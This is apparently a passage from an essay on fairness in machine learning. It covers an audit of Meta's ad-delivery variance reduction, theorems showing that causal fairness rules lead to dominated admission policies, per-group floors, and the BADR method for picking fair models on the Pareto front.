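Levelling down can also occur in systems that companies have already deployed. In 2022, Meta settled allegations by the US Department of Justice that it had delivered housing advertisements in a discriminatory way. It agreed to limit what the settlement calls *variance*, which is half the sum, over groups, of

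|group's share of the ad's views − group's share of the eligible audience's ad views|.

If men and women should each receive half of an advertisement's views but receive 40% and 60%, the variance is 10%. Meta's Variance Reduction System lowers this figure by adjusting the bids to show the advertisement to different users.

Variance depends on shares, so it can fall when fewer people from every group see an advertisement. It is also based on views rather than people. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that, if the target is an equal split, variance is zero when an advertisement is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman.

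To measure the system's effects, they ran pairs of identical advertisements, one labelled as housing, which turns the system on, and one without the label. The six advertisements they used were for things other than housing, such as hair care, golf and university courses, because leaving the label off a real housing advertisement breaks Meta's rules. Each copy had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, balanced by race and sex. They tested each advertisement on three audiences, separately for race and gender, which made 36 pairs.

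The system reduced variance. In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without it and below 10% with it. But the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more.

The researchers looked at each group's losses in the six pairs for the hair product, which Meta's algorithm tends to show to Black women. In four of the pairs, both groups saw less of the advertisement when the system was on. If the criteria are the number of people reached in each group, delivery without the system dominates in those four pairs. If variance is also a criterion, it conflicts with reach.

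The experiment has several limits. The two copies in each pair went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, but this means competition from other advertisers may explain some of the differences. Because outsiders can't see Meta's target shares, the researchers estimated them from the advertisements that ran with the system on, which makes those advertisements look closer to the target. Three of the four cases of levelling down involve gender, and the researchers had to correct their original figures for men, though they report that the correction doesn't affect their conclusions. The results for $20 advertisements also may not apply to large housing campaigns.

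In the same setting, Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that divided the $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, it reached more people of each race and gender than Meta's system did. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of views, but the result suggests that Meta could have reduced the disparity without losing so much reach.

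Simulations by Joachim Baumann and others suggested that fairness rules for advertising can equalize outcomes by making people worse off, unless the platform bears some of the cost. Baumann's *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also reports that some fairness constraints on other decisions leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

### Dominated in whose eyes?

One theoretical result seems to show that a family of fairness rules makes everyone worse off. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study rules that refer to what would have happened under other circumstances. One such rule, *counterfactual equalized odds*, when applied to college admissions, requires equal admission rates across racial groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. They prove that policies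 satisfying this rule, or either of two other kinds of causal rule, are almost always strongly dominated, meaning here that some available policy is better on every coordinate.

The coordinates in this theorem are the preferences of possible decision-makers. In the admissions example, each of them values a policy at

(expected number of graduates) + λ × (expected number of students from an underrepresented group),

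where λ is zero or more and differs between decision-makers. The proof for counterfactual equalized odds goes roughly as follows:

1. For decision-makers like these, a non-dominated policy must set a threshold for each group and admit the applicants above it, ranked by their chance of graduating.
2. Equal admission rates among future graduates tie the groups' thresholds together, and the number of places then fixes them. At most one set of thresholds is left.
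3. These thresholds would also have to produce equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate. This happens only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the applicant pool would upset it.

Suppose a college with 100 places follows a causal rule and admits 75 majority and 25 minority students, of whom 60 will graduate. Another policy would admit 70 majority and 30 minority students, of whom 65 would graduate. The second policy scores 5 + 5λ higher, so every decision-maker in the family prefers it. But majority applicants lose five places under it, so if the policies are scored on the number of places each group gets, neither dominates the other.

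The theorem therefore doesn't show that causal fairness rules harm every group. It also doesn't apply to anyone who values the causal rule for its own sake, or who would rather have fewer minority students. Its conclusion still matters for a college that adopted the rule to increase diversity without losing graduates, because another policy would do better on both.

Some of these rules have extreme consequences. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that applicants would have had the same chance of admission if they had belonged to another racial group, allowing for the effect this would have had on their test scores. In the paper's example, a college can meet this requirement only by giving every applicant the same chance:

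1. Take the applicants with the highest chance of admission. In another racial group, they might have had any test score.
2. Their average chance across those scores must equal the highest chance. This is possible only if every score in that group carries the highest chance.
3. Every other applicant might also have had any of those scores, and so must have the same chance.

Nilforoshan and colleagues found a partial exception in *counterfactual predictive parity*, which requires only that the same share of rejected applicants in each group would have graduated if admitted. A policy that meets it can avoid being dominated, except in some common cases where the underrepresented group has a lower average graduation rate.

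### Floors for each group

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend replacing equal rates with a minimum rate for every group, which they call "levelling up". In the cancer example, the developer could require a recall of at least 75% for each group. Recall would stay at 80% for White patients and rise to 75% for Black patients. This would lose 15² = 225 units of accuracy, slightly more than the 200 lost by equalising at 70%, but the system would find more cancers in both groups. The extra errors would be false alarms, which lead to unnecessary scans and are usually less harmful than missed cancers.

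A floor never gives the agency a reason to level down. If a policy meets the floor for every group, so does any policy that dominates it when each group's score is a separate criterion. A limit on the gap between groups can give the agency such a reason. A maximum gap of 5 points rules out B and allows G, even though B is better for the majority and equally good for the minority. A usefulness floor of 57 allows both, so the agency can choose B.

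The no-harm condition also sets floors, one for each group at its baseline score. Setting the floors by need instead allows a policy to correct an unfair starting point, because a group far above its floor can lose something. But somebody has to decide what people need. A floor also does nothing about inequality above it. With a floor of 57, the agency could accept 95 for the majority and 57 for the minority, even if another policy offered 90 and 80.

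### Searching only the Pareto front

An agency that cares about gaps above the floor can choose the policy on the Pareto front with the smallest gap, as Viviano and Bradic propose for social programmes. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) applies the same idea to training prediction models, using a method called BADR.

The usual way to train a fairer model is to minimise average error plus a penalty for unfairness. When Tanji and colleagues tried this on three samples of employment data, with men and women as the groups, larger penalties moved the models well away from the Pareto front of the two groups' errors.

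BADR works on two levels. At the lower level, it gives each group a weight and finds the model that minimizes the weighted sum of the groups' errors. If all the weights are positive, this model is non-dominated. At the upper level, it adjusts the weights to reduce whatever measure of unfairness the developer has chosen. That measure affects the model only through the weights, so the search can't reduce unfairness by making a group's predictions needlessly worse.

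Across 102 data sets, BADR's models had an average test accuracy of 76.3%, against 76.4% for models that gave both sexes equal weight. Their average unfairness was 0.295, compared with 0.318 to 0.347 for the four comparison methods. In 40 runs that predicted quantities such as students' grades, BADR again had the lowest unfairness, with a slightly larger error than equal weighting. All the comparison methods also stay on the Pareto front, so these results don't show how much smaller the gap would have been with models off the front. An agency that agrees with Temkin might want to know that before ruling those models out.

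The method may also miss the fairest point on the front, because unfairness can have several low points along it and Tanji and colleagues prove only that the search approaches a point where small changes in the weights no longer reduce unfairness. They guarantee that the result is non-dominated only for error on the training data, and only if each group's error is a strongly convex function of the model's parameters, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. Regularised logistic regression meets this condition, but large neural networks don't. A language model developer can still train several versions, measure each group's results on new data, discard any version that another dominates, and then compare the gaps between groups in the rest.
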